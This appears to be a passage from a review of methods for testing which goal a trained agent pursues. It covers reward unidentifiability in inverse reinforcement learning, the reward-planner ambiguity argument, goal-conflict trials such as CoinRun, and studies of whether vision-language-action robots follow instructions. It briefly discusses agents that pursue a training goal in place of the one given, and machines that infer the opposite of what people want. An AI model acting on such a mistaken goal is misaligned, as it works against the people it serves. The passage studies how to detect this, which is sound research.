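The gridworld test shows that the calculation works on simple scripts, but a trained network can be more complicated. The devices in this test could react only to the kind of square in front of them. A network that had memorised the right move for every square would still be a device in the ordinary sense, but the test might classify it as an agent because none of these simple rules could reproduce its moves. The result therefore depends on which rules the experimenter allows, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is relative to the observer.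 Langosco and colleagues add that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

### Can behaviour settle which goal an agent has?

The most serious objection to any conflict test is that a finite set of observations always fits more than one goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies this problem for methods that infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which action is best, so no experiment can detect the difference.

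The ambiguity matters when two goals would lead to different behaviour in a situation the experimenter has not tried. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x and sometimes passes through square y. It may value only x, or also value y a little. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, it must value y too.

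Amin and Singh prove that well-chosen environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. If an experimenter can freely rearrange the possible moves between d states, the number of experiments needed to recover every state's reward to within ε grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). The recovered rewards are correct up to rescaling and an added constant. An agent that values every state equally is an exception, because any behaviour is optimal for it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

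In the simulations, the experimenter could change the 10×10 maze only by adding or removing walls, and the best square was worth 10. Even the best single-maze method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what goes wrong without this assumption. They split an agent into a reward R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The resulting policy is

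π = p(R).

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose a stockroom robot always goes to the right-hand shelf. It may want to go right and plan well, or it may want to go left and always choose the worst action for that goal. Both explanations predict the same movement in every possible trial, so more conflict trials cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little complexity.

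Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goal requires an assumption about how the agent plans, and that observation alone cannot supply this assumption. Dissociation tests assume that an agent that competently approaches and takes an object is pursuing that object. A competence control cannot prove this, because a robot that plans backwards would behave identically in the control.

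For most purposes, though, a test doesn't need to distinguish descriptions that predict the same behaviour everywhere. Someone who asks the robot for an item needs to know which shelf it will go to, and both descriptions predict the same shelf. The difference matters more for the problem Armstrong and Mindermann addressed, where a machine watches people to learn what they want and then acts on their behalf. If it inferred the opposite reward, it would work against them.

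Some rival goals predict different behaviour from the given goal in certain situations. An experimenter can rule these out one at a time by building trials in which pursuing the rival goal would lead to the wrong action. If a robot takes a red mug from the left as requested, it may be following the request, going left or choosing red objects. Moving the mug to the right tests whether it just goes left. Asking for a blue bowl on the same table tests whether it just chooses red. Each trial needs repeating, since one surprising run could be a slip.

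The permeable wall in CoinRun likewise ruled out "reach the wall" but not "keep moving right". It also did not rule out "get as far as possible from the starting point", because the character always starts at the far left and would move right under either goal. Starting the character in the right half of a level would distinguish these two goals.

If an agent repeatedly and competently pursues a frequent training goal when given a held-out one, that is enough to show that it does not always pursue the goal it was given. Reaching the held-out goal is weaker evidence that it does, because this rules out only the rival explanations that predict a different result in those trials, and nobody can list every rival explanation. Confidence that the agent follows its instructions should therefore depend more on how varied the conflicts between goals were than on how many times the experimenter repeated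 one of them.

### Reaching the goal and following directions

An instruction may specify a method as well as a goal, and an agent can follow one without the other. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "what-level" instructions, such as putting a carrot on a plate, from "how-level" instructions, such as holding the carrot by its green end.

Researchers collected 390 failed runs from three general-purpose vision-language-action models and restarted each from the same state. A vision-language model had generated a short correction from each failure, such as to move the gripper further to one side. The researchers also tried a reversed correction and a plain retry with a new random seed.

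| Second attempt | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Retry without a correction | 28.2% |
| Correction | 12.8% |
| Reversed correction | 11.8% |

One in eight failed runs succeeded when rerun with corrections, but far more succeeded when retried without any advice. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the corrections, because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had already led to failure. However, runs with reversed corrections kept the same seed and succeeded almost as often as those with real ones, so there is little sign that the advice helped the robots.

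Park and colleagues then trained five VLAs on instructions that described each stage of a movement. In about 84% of cases, these models moved the robot further in the stated direction when given a correction than when given its opposite. The figure was about 53% for models without this training, and chance would give 50%. The new training therefore made the movement depend on the words, as the last of the six checks requires. But the trained models did not get much better at completing the task. Corrections rescued only 12.1% of their failed runs, while retries rescued 14.4%.

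A robot can also complete the task while ignoring the directions. To measure this, Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, three simulated tasks whose instructions include a condition that the image does not reveal. The robot has to grasp a carrot by a particular end, place a spoon on the near or far half of a towel, or approach a carrot from the side that an invisible barrier leaves open. Each task uses both versions of its condition equally often, so a robot that always grasped the carrot's green end would be right half the time.

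| Task | Task completed | Condition met, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 42.5% | 35.3% |
| Place | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| Path | 20.8% | 0% |

On Grasp and Place, these combined results from the five models with the new training show no sign that the robots followed the conditions. However, the last column leaves out runs in which the robot grasped the correct end and then dropped the carrot. Counting the first grasp in every run would show how often this happened.

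The robot met the condition in none of the 25 completed Path runs. A robot with an even chance of meeting it would almost never fail 25 times in a row, so 50% cannot be the right base rate for this task. The arm's usual route may cross the barrier whichever side it is on. Running the same scenes without mentioning the barrier would measure the base rate.
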